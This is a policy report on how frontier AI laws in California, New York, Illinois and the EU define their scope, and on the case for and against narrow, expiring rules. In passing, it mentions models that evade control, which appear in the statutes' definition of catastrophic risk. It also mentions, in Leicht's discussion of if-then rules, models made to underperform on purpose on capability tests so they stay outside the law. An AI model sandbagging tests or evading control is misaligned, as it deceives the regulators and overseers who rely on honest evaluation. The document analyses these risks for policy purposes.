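# Narrow, Expiring Rules for Frontier AI: The Case For and Against

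## What lawmakers must choose when they write frontier AI rules

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a chapter with much the same purpose. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills, codes and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds wide agreement that a developer should assess the risk of catastrophic harm, take steps to reduce it, and publish a document that explains how. The frameworks differ on which companies, models and risks these duties should cover.

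Scope is hard to settle because the technology keeps changing, and a definition that covers the right models in 2026 may cover the wrong ones in 2030. Some people therefore want lawmakers to describe today's models precisely and let the law expire after a few years, so that legislators have to write it again. Others prefer broad, lasting wording and an agency that keeps it current. Each position combines several drafting decisions, which existing laws show can be made separately.

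### How the present laws draw their scope

Most definitions start from the term *foundation model*, meaning a model that is trained on broad data and can be put to many uses. Under California's SB 53, as reproduced from the official text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law does not require the model to work with language, so one trained on video or robot movements could qualify if its data were broad enough and its uses varied enough.

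Many models fit that description, so a frontier law needs a further test, usually training compute. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a law applies. CSIS explains the abbreviation as operations per second, but the thresholds in the laws are totals.

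Defining frontier models by training compute has practical advantages. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is easy to measure and verify, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that capabilities tend to rise with it. The paper also warns that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. A compute threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones.

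Under SB 53, a *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, too few to meet the definition. If the company then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

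California also distinguishes between companies by revenue, so much of its law's practical reach doesn't depend on how their models work. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to the large ones.

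New York started with a more complicated definition. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered models whose compute cost more than $5 million if they were made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. In a signing memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced New York's definitions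 with California's and take effect on 1 January 2027.

This change made the law more uniform, widening its coverage in one respect and narrowing it in another. Because the cost floor is gone, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations stays covered however cheap computing becomes. But the distillation clause was also removed, so a small model that gets much of its ability from a large one is covered only if its own training passes the threshold.

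Illinois then adopted California's definitions in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A draft federal bill also uses California's wording, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

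The EU's AI Act classifies models mainly by capability. Article 51, in the European Commission's published text, defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. Maldonado points out that the Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard moves as the best models improve. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds until someone disproves it.

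A provider whose model meets the test must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, the provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. The hypothetical model of 8 × 10^25 operations, which California's law would not cover until its reinforcement learning, would fall under the EU's presumption from the start. Its developer could try to rebut that presumption, but the American definitions include no such option.

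### Four choices that debates run together

Lawmakers must decide how precisely to define a law's scope, whether to tie that scope to a specific technology, whether the law expires, and who may update it. They can make each of these decisions separately, though people arguing about "narrow" and "flexible" AI laws often treat them as one.

The more precise a law is, the less judgment it takes to tell what it covers. A threshold such as 10^26 operations leaves little to argue about once a developer has counted them. A standard such as "high impact capabilities" requires more judgment, which lets a regulator deal with unexpected cases but leaves companies less certain whether the law covers them.

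Lawmakers define a *technology-neutral rule* by effects, risks or conduct, whatever technology produces them. A *narrow rule* fixes its scope precisely by features of present technology. A rule can be precise or tied to a technology without being both. California's $500 million revenue line is exact, but it could also be used in a law about railways. The EU's capability test is open-ended, but it applies only to general-purpose AI models.

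The American statutes contain elements of both kinds of rule. All three define catastrophic risk by its effects. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. That language would need little change to cover software of any design. As written, though, it applies only to frontier models, so the compute threshold excludes most systems regardless of the harm they could cause. California's whistleblower provisions are a partial exception because they define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models generally. They therefore protect a frontier developer's safety staff when they report a danger from a model below the threshold of 10^26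 operations.

Whether a rule expires is a separate choice from how precise it is and what technology it covers. California, New York and Illinois wrote narrow rules, but the operative sections of their laws set no end date. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". However, the statute does not require later legislatures to act.

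The last choice is who, besides the legislature, may change a definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the key definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It has to consider, among other things, whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply and whether an outsider could verify the answer. The department reports to the legislature and cannot change the threshold itself. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements, but the statute gives it no express authority to change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold without a new statute, an arrangement known as *delegated updating*.

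California came close to the European arrangement. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 allowed the state attorney general to adopt a different threshold based on development cost, benchmark performance or company size (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). The enacted text omits that power. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have delegated only part of the definition. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute figure, which would have stayed at 10^26 until the agency acted. Only the legislature could have changed the accompanying $100 million cost floor.

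| Law | How precise is the scope? | Is it tied to a technology? | Does it expire? | Who may update the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Precise: 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for the fullest duties | Yes: foundation models and training compute | No end date | Legislature; a state department recommends changes yearly from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Precise: same figures | Yes: same terms | No end date | Legislature; an office recommends changes yearly from 2028 and writes implementing rules |
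| Illinois SB 315 | Precise: same figures | Yes: same terms | No end date | Legislature; an agency may recommend changes in yearly reports from 2029 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Mixed: a presumption at 10^25 operations and an open capability test | Partly: general-purpose AI models, judged by capability as well as compute | No end date; periodic review | EU legislature; the Commission may amend thresholds |

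### How sunset, review and sunrise clauses work

A *sunset clause* ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It can be a single sentence. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reprints one because the bill also amends the state's list of exemptions from public-records requests. The exemption on that list for data from automated license plate readers is "inoperative on and after July 1, 2028". The bill's AI provisions have no sunset clause.

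A fuller sunset clause also sets out a procedure for deciding whether to renew the law. Suppose Illinois had set SB 315 to expire on 6 July 2029, three years after the governor signed it. Some months before then, a designated body would evaluate the law against criteria in the statute, such as whether the audits had uncovered real failures and how much the audits had cost. Legislators would consider the findings and vote on whether to renew the law, with or without changes. If they voted against renewal or didn't vote at all, the duties would lapse, and companies would be subject only to whatever other law applied, which is called the *fallback*.

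A three-year sunset can leave lawmakers little evidence to judge a law by. Illinois's framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, and the agency's first annual report is due by 1 January 2029. Under a three-year term, legislators deciding on renewal in the spring of 2029 would have one report and little more than a year of experience with the main duties. A sunset clause meant to make lawmakers learn from experience needs a term long enough to provide it, even when the duties begin well after signature.

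*Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, a commentary by Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, sets out the main kinds of sunset clause. An unqualified sunset ends the law, which suits emergency powers in a pandemic or a natural disaster. If the law can be renewed, lawmakers have to choose the length of the trial period, the criteria for evaluation, the size of the majority needed to renew, and whether a renewed law expires again or becomes permanent. The last choice matters a great deal to anyone who wants legislators to keep rewriting AI law, because a law that becomes permanent on its first renewal forces them to revisit it only once. Frazier also warns that a vague clause leaves companies unsure whether the law will survive and how far they should adapt to it.

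A drafter can even reverse the default of a sunset clause, so that a power continues past its end date unless lawmakers act to stop it. Under *Article 97*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission's power to amend the AI Act's threshold lasts five years and then renews automatically, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends.

A *review clause* also leaves the law in place when nobody acts, but it requires that the law be examined at intervals. The AI Act has several. *Article 112*, in the European Commission's text, requires the Commission to report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, with a proposal for amendment "where appropriate". If the EU's legislators ignore a damning report, the Act continues unchanged, whereas under a sunset clause the same inaction would end the law.

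Reviews can lead to a great deal of revision or to almost none. Frazier, who recommends them as a minimum where a sunset clause is politically infeasible, reports that nine American federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 of their regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies, covering the period up to 2014, found that agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time. Those agencies could rewrite the regulations they reviewed, whereas California's Department of Technology can only send a recommendation to legislators, so the 90 percent figure is weak evidence of what its annual reviews of SB 53 will achieve.

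A *sunrise clause* delays a law until the regulator shows it can enforce it. Frazier's example is the California Privacy Protection Agency, which missed its deadlines for writing rules under a state privacy act, leading a court to postpone enforcement. A sunrise clause could instead have delayed the act's obligations until the agency had hired a stated number of technical and operational staff. A late start date alone is not enough, because the date arrives whether or not the regulator is ready. However, a hostile governor or a thrifty budget committee could prevent a law with a sunrise clause from ever taking effect by keeping the agency understaffed.

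California's SB 53 has something close to a sunrise clause in its plan for a public computing cluster, which takes effect only once the state appropriates money for it. The group that designs the cluster dissolves when it delivers its report. The law's duties on frontier developers have neither a conditional start nor an automatic end.

### The claim, and who argues for it

This report examines the claim that legislatures should regulate frontier AI with narrow rules that expire. Lawmakers would define the covered systems by the features of today's large language models, which are foundation models trained chiefly on text, without trying to anticipate later technology. The law would expire after a few years. Legislators, not an agency, would be responsible for updating the rules, and if they still wanted rules when the law expired, they would have to write new ones for the technology of that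 time. This proposal goes further than any of the four existing laws. The state definitions are narrow in their use of compute, but they cover all kinds of foundation models and remain in force until repealed.

Several people defend parts of this position, but none argues for narrow scope, expiry and forced re-legislation together. Frazier argues for expiry, mainly out of concern that outdated rules slow progress, but does not ask for narrow definitions. Hochul wanted more specificity in the RAISE Act and then signed a specific law with no end date. Maldonado wants the frontier category to stay small but would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly, which is much closer to the rival view. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes advantages of pairing a general definition in the statute with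 a more detailed one that an agency can revise.

The case for rules that are both narrow and expiring therefore has to combine independent arguments. Frazier's reasons for an end date would apply at least as well to a broad law, because a mistake there would affect more companies. A permanent statute can meet Hochul's demand for specificity. Anyone who wants both features has to explain what each adds to the other.

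## The case from people who fear overregulation

Writers who fear overregulation want any rule to be precisely worded, to limit how much activity a mistaken law can reach. Because precise wording goes out of date quickly, they also want an end date that removes the outdated rule. Most of these writers would prefer no AI-specific statute at all, and offer narrow, expiring rules as the least harmful option if legislators insist on passing one.

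In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, and Kevin Frazier come closest to the combined proposal. They would start from the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case on matters such as negligence and defamation, but would accept "targeted, temporary statutes" if AI creates new systemic risks that those rules can't handle. They also want any federal AI law to be "narrow, evidence-backed, and temporary".

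### What lawmakers know early on

The argument starts from how little legislators know. *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson's January 2026 article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is spread among millions of people who often can't put it into words. A legislature writing an AI rule would need to know how people will use the technology, what they would use instead, and which inventions the rule would prevent. Dickinson notes that after a century of research, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful, so he sees little hope of writing wise laws about generative AI today.

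The comparison proves less than he suggests. Governments regulate alcohol anyway, through age limits and drunk-driving laws that don't depend on knowing what a daily glass of wine does to the heart. Lawmakers can know enough to justify a modest rule even if there is a lot they don't know.

In comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the International Center for Law & Economics warns that early rules for a new technology tend to ban useful activity while missing the real harms. It would rather have agencies enforce existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while evidence about AI accumulates.

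ICLE's reason is *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Suppose a state is considering making a developer build a $10 million testing laboratory. Research due in a year has an even chance of showing that a $1 million software check works just as well. If the state orders the laboratory now, the developer spends $10 million whatever the research finds. If the state waits, the expected cost is $5.5 million. Waiting therefore saves an expected $4.5 million, but the state should still order the laboratory now if it would prevent more than $4.5 million of harm in the meantime.

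An end date protects option value less than delay does. If the state required the laboratory and the law expired three years later, the developer could stop running it but would not get the $10 million back. Option value best supports expiry when a law's costs recur, as with annual reports and audits, and supports waiting when most of the cost comes at the start.

ICLE cites commercial spaceflight as a case where waiting to regulate worked. By its account, the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 barred federal safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies still needed launch licenses, had to warn passengers of the risks in writing, and remained liable for damages. ICLE credits this policy with the growth of an industry that now includes reusable rockets and lunar landers, and says regulators have enough flight data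 to write standards based on evidence. But many of those rockets and landers carry no passengers, so a bar on passenger-safety rules can't explain much of their success. The Act's end date also had the opposite effect from a sunset clause, because if Congress did nothing, the ban on regulating would expire and regulators could write rules.

*The Innovation State* (2015), a Balkinization blog post by a scholar of temporary legislation, argues that regulators who are unsure which rules are best should experiment in favor of innovation, but does not extend this to doubt about "the risks to public health or safety". Lawmakers writing frontier AI rules don't know which duties work, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The case for experimenting therefore helps with the choice of duties but doesn't settle how much danger to tolerate in the meantime.

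### How long mistakes last

Acting too early does more harm when a bad law is hard to correct, and Dickinson and Frazier argue that statutes are "sticky". Once a law is in force, companies reorganize around it, and a compliance industry grows up with an interest in keeping it. A big state's mistake can also spread, as they argue happened with California's flammability rule for furniture. The rule in effect became a national standard and helped to make potentially toxic flame retardants common before people understood the health risks. Brookings' *Experimenting with experimentation*, which proposes temporary trials of technology policy, likewise argues that because reforms are hard to pass, a heavily criticized change to Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites that host users' posts, has little chance of repeal.

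Frazier illustrates the problem with an example from the technology writer Timothy B. Lee. Federal regulations require truckers to set out warning triangles when they stop on the road. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this, so a company might have to pay someone to ride along. Warning lights on the truck could do the same job, but when Frazier wrote, regulators had not approved them and some unions wanted to keep the triangles. He argues that sunset clauses would prevent this sort of problem.

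The later history of the triangle rule only partly supports him. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, wrote in its post *Standing Up for Safety* that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) rejected its request for an exemption in December 2024 after two years of review. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) calls the rule a de facto ban, but Aurora wrote that it could comply and would launch its driverless trucks on schedule. In October 2025 the agency gave Aurora a waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab.

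A sunset clause would have been a blunt way to get this result. Unless regulators renewed the rule, its expiry would also have ended the triangle requirement for trucks with human drivers, where it still makes sense. The waiver covered the new technology and left the rest of the rule in place. Aurora still had to bear the delay, which was not unusual. ICLE reports that when General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car in January 2018, regulators took 15 months to invite public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without a decision.

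State legislators have corrected AI laws much faster than the word "sticky" suggests. Many state AI laws passed in the past few years have since been significantly changed or delayed, according to Cooley's *State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado postponed its 2024 law on high-risk AI systems to June 2026, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act about three months after the governor signed it. However, legislators made both changes before companies had to comply, when few had adapted their operations to the law. Dickinson and Frazier's argument is mainly about what happens after companies start complying. Legislators have shown that they can fix mistakes visible in a law's text, but it is too early to tell whether they will fix mistakes in the frontier laws that emerge only in use.

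### Why the wording should be narrow

Broad wording can reach conduct nobody meant to regulate. Dickinson's example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hackers. It prohibits exceeding "authorized access" to a computer. Ten years later Congress extended the Act to almost any machine connected to the internet. Once computers were common in offices, prosecutors and employers could argue that workers broke federal law when they checked personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that people exceed their access when they obtain information that is off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to see.

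A vague frontier AI law could have a similar effect. If it covered any model that posed an "unreasonable risk", a small company might drop a harmless project because it couldn't afford to find out whether the law applied. By contrast, a company whose model took 10^24 operations to train knows that California's SB 53 does not cover it.

Dickinson advises lawmakers to "default to generality" rather than write narrow AI statutes, and to let courts apply the broad doctrines of property, contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs). He trusts those doctrines because courts apply them after a dispute arises, when the facts are known, whereas the anti-hacking law threatened people with prosecution even when they had harmed no one. He also sees a trade-off between specificity and durability, because rules that describe today's technology become outdated. Someone who accepts that trade-off but still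 thinks a statute is necessary has good reason to give a narrow one an end date.

Others who share his worries praise a narrow statute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, welcomes SB 53 because it has a clear scope, sets no rigid technical requirements, and doesn't make developers get approval before they release a model. The law's publication and incident-reporting duties also give lawmakers information they need to write better rules later. This is a strong point in its favor for people who think that early rules rest on poor knowledge.

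The commentary also warns that reports under SB 53 could become a formality, since large developers must file summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter even when nothing has changed. Dickinson and Frazier raise the same concern about federal environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each, though the government has little information about their benefits.

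Reason Foundation also worries about the threshold of 10^26 operations. It says algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. If that continued for four years, a developer could match the performance of a 10^26 model with an eighth of the compute and stay well below the threshold. Dickinson and Frazier fear instead that growing compute budgets will push many more models over the threshold than legislators intended. Both could happen at once, so that the law covers ordinary large models but misses efficient, dangerous ones. Reason Foundation wants California to keep updating the definition, while Dickinson and Frazier want statutes to expire unless evidence supports renewal.

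Narrow wording also protects small companies less than it seems to. SB 53's revenue line exempts them from its heaviest duties, but Frazier reports in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) that startups dispute whether such carve-outs spare them. Engine, a group that represents startups, explains in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that rules for the largest models still affect the companies that build products on them. A startup doesn't have to file SB 53's reports, but it could still pay more for a model or wait longer for its release, no matter how precise the law's definition is.

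### Why the rule should expire by default

The idea of making every technology law expire predates the debate about frontier AI. In Technology Liberation Front's *On Fast Firms, Slow Regulators, Antitrust & the Digital Economy* (2012), Adam Thierer, now a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed that every new technology law end 18 months after enactment. He took the term from Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computers' processing power doubles about every 18 months. Governments would also review existing laws and repeal those they couldn't justify. Legislators could reenact a rule only after a cost-benefit analysis and a clear showing of "tangible harm or actual market failure". His *3 reforms to translate permissionless innovation into public policy* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017) lengthened the term to two years and proposed that opponents of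 a new technology should have to show that it is against the public interest.

If Illinois's SB 315 expired after 18 months or two years, legislators would have even less evidence than under a three-year sunset. An 18-month term would end the law five days after its main duties begin, and a two-year term would end it about six months before the state agency's first annual report.

Dickinson and Frazier don't set a fixed term. They think the main benefit of a sunset clause is that it shifts the burden of proof to a law's supporters. Instead of opponents having to persuade the legislature to repeal the law, supporters have to show that it works when it is due to expire, for example that required audits reduce risk and don't just generate paperwork. In a 2026 article, Frazier complains that many state AI laws lack both a sunset clause and enough support for collecting the data needed to judge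 whether they work.

They also expect expiry to guard against capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own benefit, but this argument is less convincing. Dickinson argues that the biggest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, in part because legislators depend on them for expertise. If so, a law that legislators must rewrite every few years gives those companies repeated chances to influence it.

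Frazier admits that sunset clauses often fail in practice. Legislators may win over a bill's opponents by promising a serious review later. But the politics may have changed by then, or the review may leave out critical information, and the temporary law becomes permanent. Frazier considers these problems solvable, and suggests that AI researchers help legislators choose objective criteria and that university law centers study each law's effects and publish the results before the vote on renewal.

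Frazier is more pessimistic when writing with Dickinson. Adaptive statutes require legislators to fund evaluators, revisit their choices and explain changes that look like backtracking, but elections reward visible action. Dickinson and Frazier therefore conclude that the United States "probably won't see adaptive statutes" and turn to the common law instead. This weakens the practical case for expiring rules, because they expect the legislators who would have to review the law to neglect that work.

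Even a well-run sunset clause creates uncertainty for the companies it covers. A developer deciding whether to hire a compliance team or build a more secure data center has to guess whether the legal duty will last as long as the investment. Frazier argues that clear criteria and independent evaluators would let companies judge whether a law is likely to be renewed, though legislators could still ignore the evaluation. Permanent laws can also change quickly, as New York's rapid rewrite shows, and companies at least know a sunset date in advance.

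How much the uncertainty matters depends on the length of the term and the kind of duty. ICLE praises the spaceflight law for giving investors a stable and predictable environment, and by its account that law's bar on safety rules lasted nearly two decades. Aurora's experience suggests that companies want longer terms. FMCSA's *Cover Letter to Aurora Operations Inc* (2026) granted the company another limited waiver on 8 April 2026, and a week later FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) sought comments on Aurora's application for a five-year exemption. An 18-month law that required expensive new facilities would be hard to plan around. A five-year law that required published safety plans and incident reports would cause far less trouble, because companies would pay most of the cost year by year and could stop when the law ended.

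### Whether a preference for expiry is a preference for no rule

Critics can fairly suspect that some supporters of sunset clauses just want the rules to disappear. Dickinson and Frazier invite this suspicion when they write that "doing nothing may be the best option of all". A good test is to ask what evidence would persuade each author to renew a rule or make it stricter.

Thierer's 2012 proposal allows reenactment but sets a standard that a successful safety law could hardly meet. He says "conjectural harms" cannot justify keeping a rule. If a law prevented a catastrophe, its supporters would have no tangible harm to point to and would have to rely on a prediction of what would have happened without it. Reports of near misses might help, but only if legislators accepted them as evidence. His later position on AI is more open to rules. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing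 on "AI at a Crossroads"*, urged Congress to preempt, or override, state regulation of frontier models, and said it could also consider federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. He wanted a strict cost-benefit analysis of any such policy but did not propose an end date.

ICLE would accept stricter rules if the evidence supported them. It recommends sunset provisions and periodic review for future AI regulations, and it presents the delay in regulating spaceflight as a way to gather data for later safety standards. Reason Foundation supports SB 53 and wants the state to use the information the law produces to refine it. It is less clearly open to tougher duties, because it treats a turn to "heavier tools" as a risk if the disclosure rules fail.

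Frazier leaves the most room for renewal. The sunset clauses he describes let legislators extend a law that meets its criteria, and he would reserve regulatory intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". A record of serious incidents would presumably meet that standard, but a forecast of catastrophe might not. Much of the disagreement about frontier AI concerns dangers that have not yet caused measurable harm.

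The suspicion best fits the article Dickinson wrote alone, which he calls "a defense of doing less". He holds that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general", but he accepts lawsuits and public enforcement once a technology has injured someone. On that view, a frontier AI law that expired would normally need no replacement until AI had caused a harm that existing law could not handle.

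## The case from people who fear catastrophic risk

People who fear an AI catastrophe can want the same kind of law for the opposite reason. They expect its replacement to be stricter. A permanent law written in 2026 might be too weak for the models of 2029, and legislators who believed they had already dealt with AI might see no need to revisit it.

People who fear catastrophic risk have four arguments for narrow, expiring rules. A precise rule can be stricter because it binds few companies, it is easier to enforce and to defend in court, and it can pass sooner. An end date also keeps a weak first law from becoming a permanent limit.

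### A forerunner in surveillance law

The scholarly forerunner is "The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws", a 2010 *Texas Law Review* article by the law professor Paul Ohm. Ohm argued that technology-neutral wording is a choice, and usually the wrong one for laws on government surveillance, although most people who had considered the question treated it as a principle.

Ohm's main example is the Pen Register Act of 1986, which governs how the government collects records of whom people contact, but not what they say. It originally covered devices that identified the "numbers dialed" on a telephone line. That wording could be read to cover cordless and mobile phones but not the internet, so the Justice Department had to ask Congress to change it. Congress refused the first few times, partly because privacy advocates objected, and agreed after the attacks of September 2001.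 The new wording covers all "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". He thinks Congress gave up its say over later technologies by adopting it.

Neutral wording can also allow a law to be applied far beyond the evidence behind it. A 1994 statute required telecommunications carriers to build networks that police could tap. The evidence Congress heard was almost entirely about digital telephone switches, but it wrote the law in general terms. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband and internet calls over the objections of libraries and universities.

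Ohm calls the effect of narrow wording a "technology sunset" and prefers it to an end date, because nobody can predict the right date. Had the 1986 law expired after four years, Congress would have had little to discuss in 1990. With a ten-year term, the first review would have come in 1996, when the internet was still young, and the next in 2006, which would have been too late. The outdated wording instead raised the question about five years after Americans began going online in large numbers.

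Ohm supports narrow scope and wants legislators to return to the subject, but he thinks a fixed expiry date is the worse way to bring them back. He also warns against too much detail, and calls it a mistake that Congress once identified an FBI program by its model number, DCS-1000, in a reporting requirement. He suggests describing a technology one or two steps more generally than the product that caused the concern. An AI law that followed this advice would use a category broader than "ChatGPT" but narrower than "software", as California's definition of a frontier model does.

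Ohm's account of how legislators come back to a subject transfers poorly to AI. The Justice Department wanted clear authority over internet records, so it kept asking Congress for it. An AI developer whose new system falls outside an old definition gains freedom and has no reason to ask for a new law. Safety advocates would have to ask instead, and they have far less influence than the Justice Department. Ohm also assumed that the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and the phone companies' fear of lawsuits would restrain the government once a statute stopped applying. Without such background rules, he writes, Congress could not enact technology-specific laws at all.

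A technology sunset also takes effect only when the law's definition no longer fits new models. A new model can have alarming abilities and still fit the old definition, leaving the law in force with duties that are now too light. An end date would prompt legislators to revisit the law even then, which is a reason to combine expiry with narrow wording.

### Asking more of fewer companies

Legislators can require a few rich companies to take expensive precautions that they could never require of everyone who builds an AI product. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, took this approach in a framework published in June. The framework would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Those companies would have to publish a risk report at least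 every six months, give an independent evaluator access to their best models, and regularly test their own security by attacking it. The government would gain a way to block or deter dangerous releases and, in extreme cases, to restrict models already in use.

The spending test in Anthropic's framework closes a gap in California's SB 53. A company that spent $1.5 billion on AI research but had only $100 million in revenue would escape the law's heaviest duties, whereas the framework would cover it if its models passed the compute threshold. Sharp thresholds also encourage avoidance. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold. Companies gain more from such avoidance when the duties are stricter.

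Narrow scope makes strict duties feasible, but legislators still have to impose them. SB 53 applies to few companies and requires little of them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in a November 2025 paper that a large developer could comply by publishing a statement that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. The law also doesn't require a developer to reduce a substantial risk it finds in a model already on the market.

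In *A Moving Target* (2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht gives a deeper reason to tie strict rules to a particular technology. He supports measures that suit any way of building AI, such as transparency, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, but doubts that they can be expanded to address the largest problems. For a more ambitious law, lawmakers have to decide whether to regulate models, whole systems or companies, and the right choice depends on how the technology works. For example, if developers get most of their gains from the computing a model uses while it works on a task, a threshold based on training compute may cover the wrong models. Even liability law, which seems general, works better for ordinary products than for AI agents, whose actions are hard to trace to a responsible person.

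Leicht does not conclude that legislators should write rules for today's models. He describes how the EU's lawmakers kept writing rules for current technology that soon fitted it badly. They began with rules for deployed systems, but general-purpose models then became dominant. They added compute thresholds and duties to be met before release, but developers then started to improve models through longer reasoning and frequent updates, which those provisions didn't fit well. Lawmakers can't easily predict the next change either. The best chips suit many kinds of AI, so lawmakers can learn little from purchases of computing power about what developers will build. Effects on jobs and growth are easier to observe, but they may appear only after a dangerous system is in wide use.

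He also considers if-then rules, which legislators pass now but which take effect only when AI reaches a stated level of capability or economic impact. If an expert panel decides when that has happened, companies face too much uncertainty. If a specific test decides, developers can train their models to do well on it, or have them underperform on purpose to stay outside the law. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing when it passes.

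Leicht therefore thinks it is too early for comprehensive regulation, but he also opposes a moratorium on regulation. He was writing just after the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and he welcomed the result. He thought governments might need to act at any moment and could still do useful work on transparency and on building expertise within government.

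An expiring law might resolve part of his difficulty, though he doesn't discuss it. Legislators could write a strict rule for present systems that lasts only a few years, which would ease his fear that early mistakes will become entrenched. It wouldn't ease his fear of wasting political capital, because supporters would have to use more of it at every renewal.

Leicht's own description of the technology has stayed fairly accurate. In July 2025 he expected progress to come from agents trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, starting in fields such as software engineering. Eleven months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. He has an interest in the claim, but it suggests that a rule written for the technology of mid-2025 would have been useful for at least a year.

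### Enforcement and lawsuits

An agency can enforce a law more easily if it knows which companies the law covers. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) made a related argument for regulating models rather than their uses: training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of scarce chips, so training is the easiest thing to track.

A law can define exactly which companies it covers but leave their duties vague. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gives Illinois's law as an example. It defines the covered companies exactly, but its audits need only follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the companies pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He also reports that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory account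 of how it handles risk, and he sees no realistic way to make the company publish more under that law.

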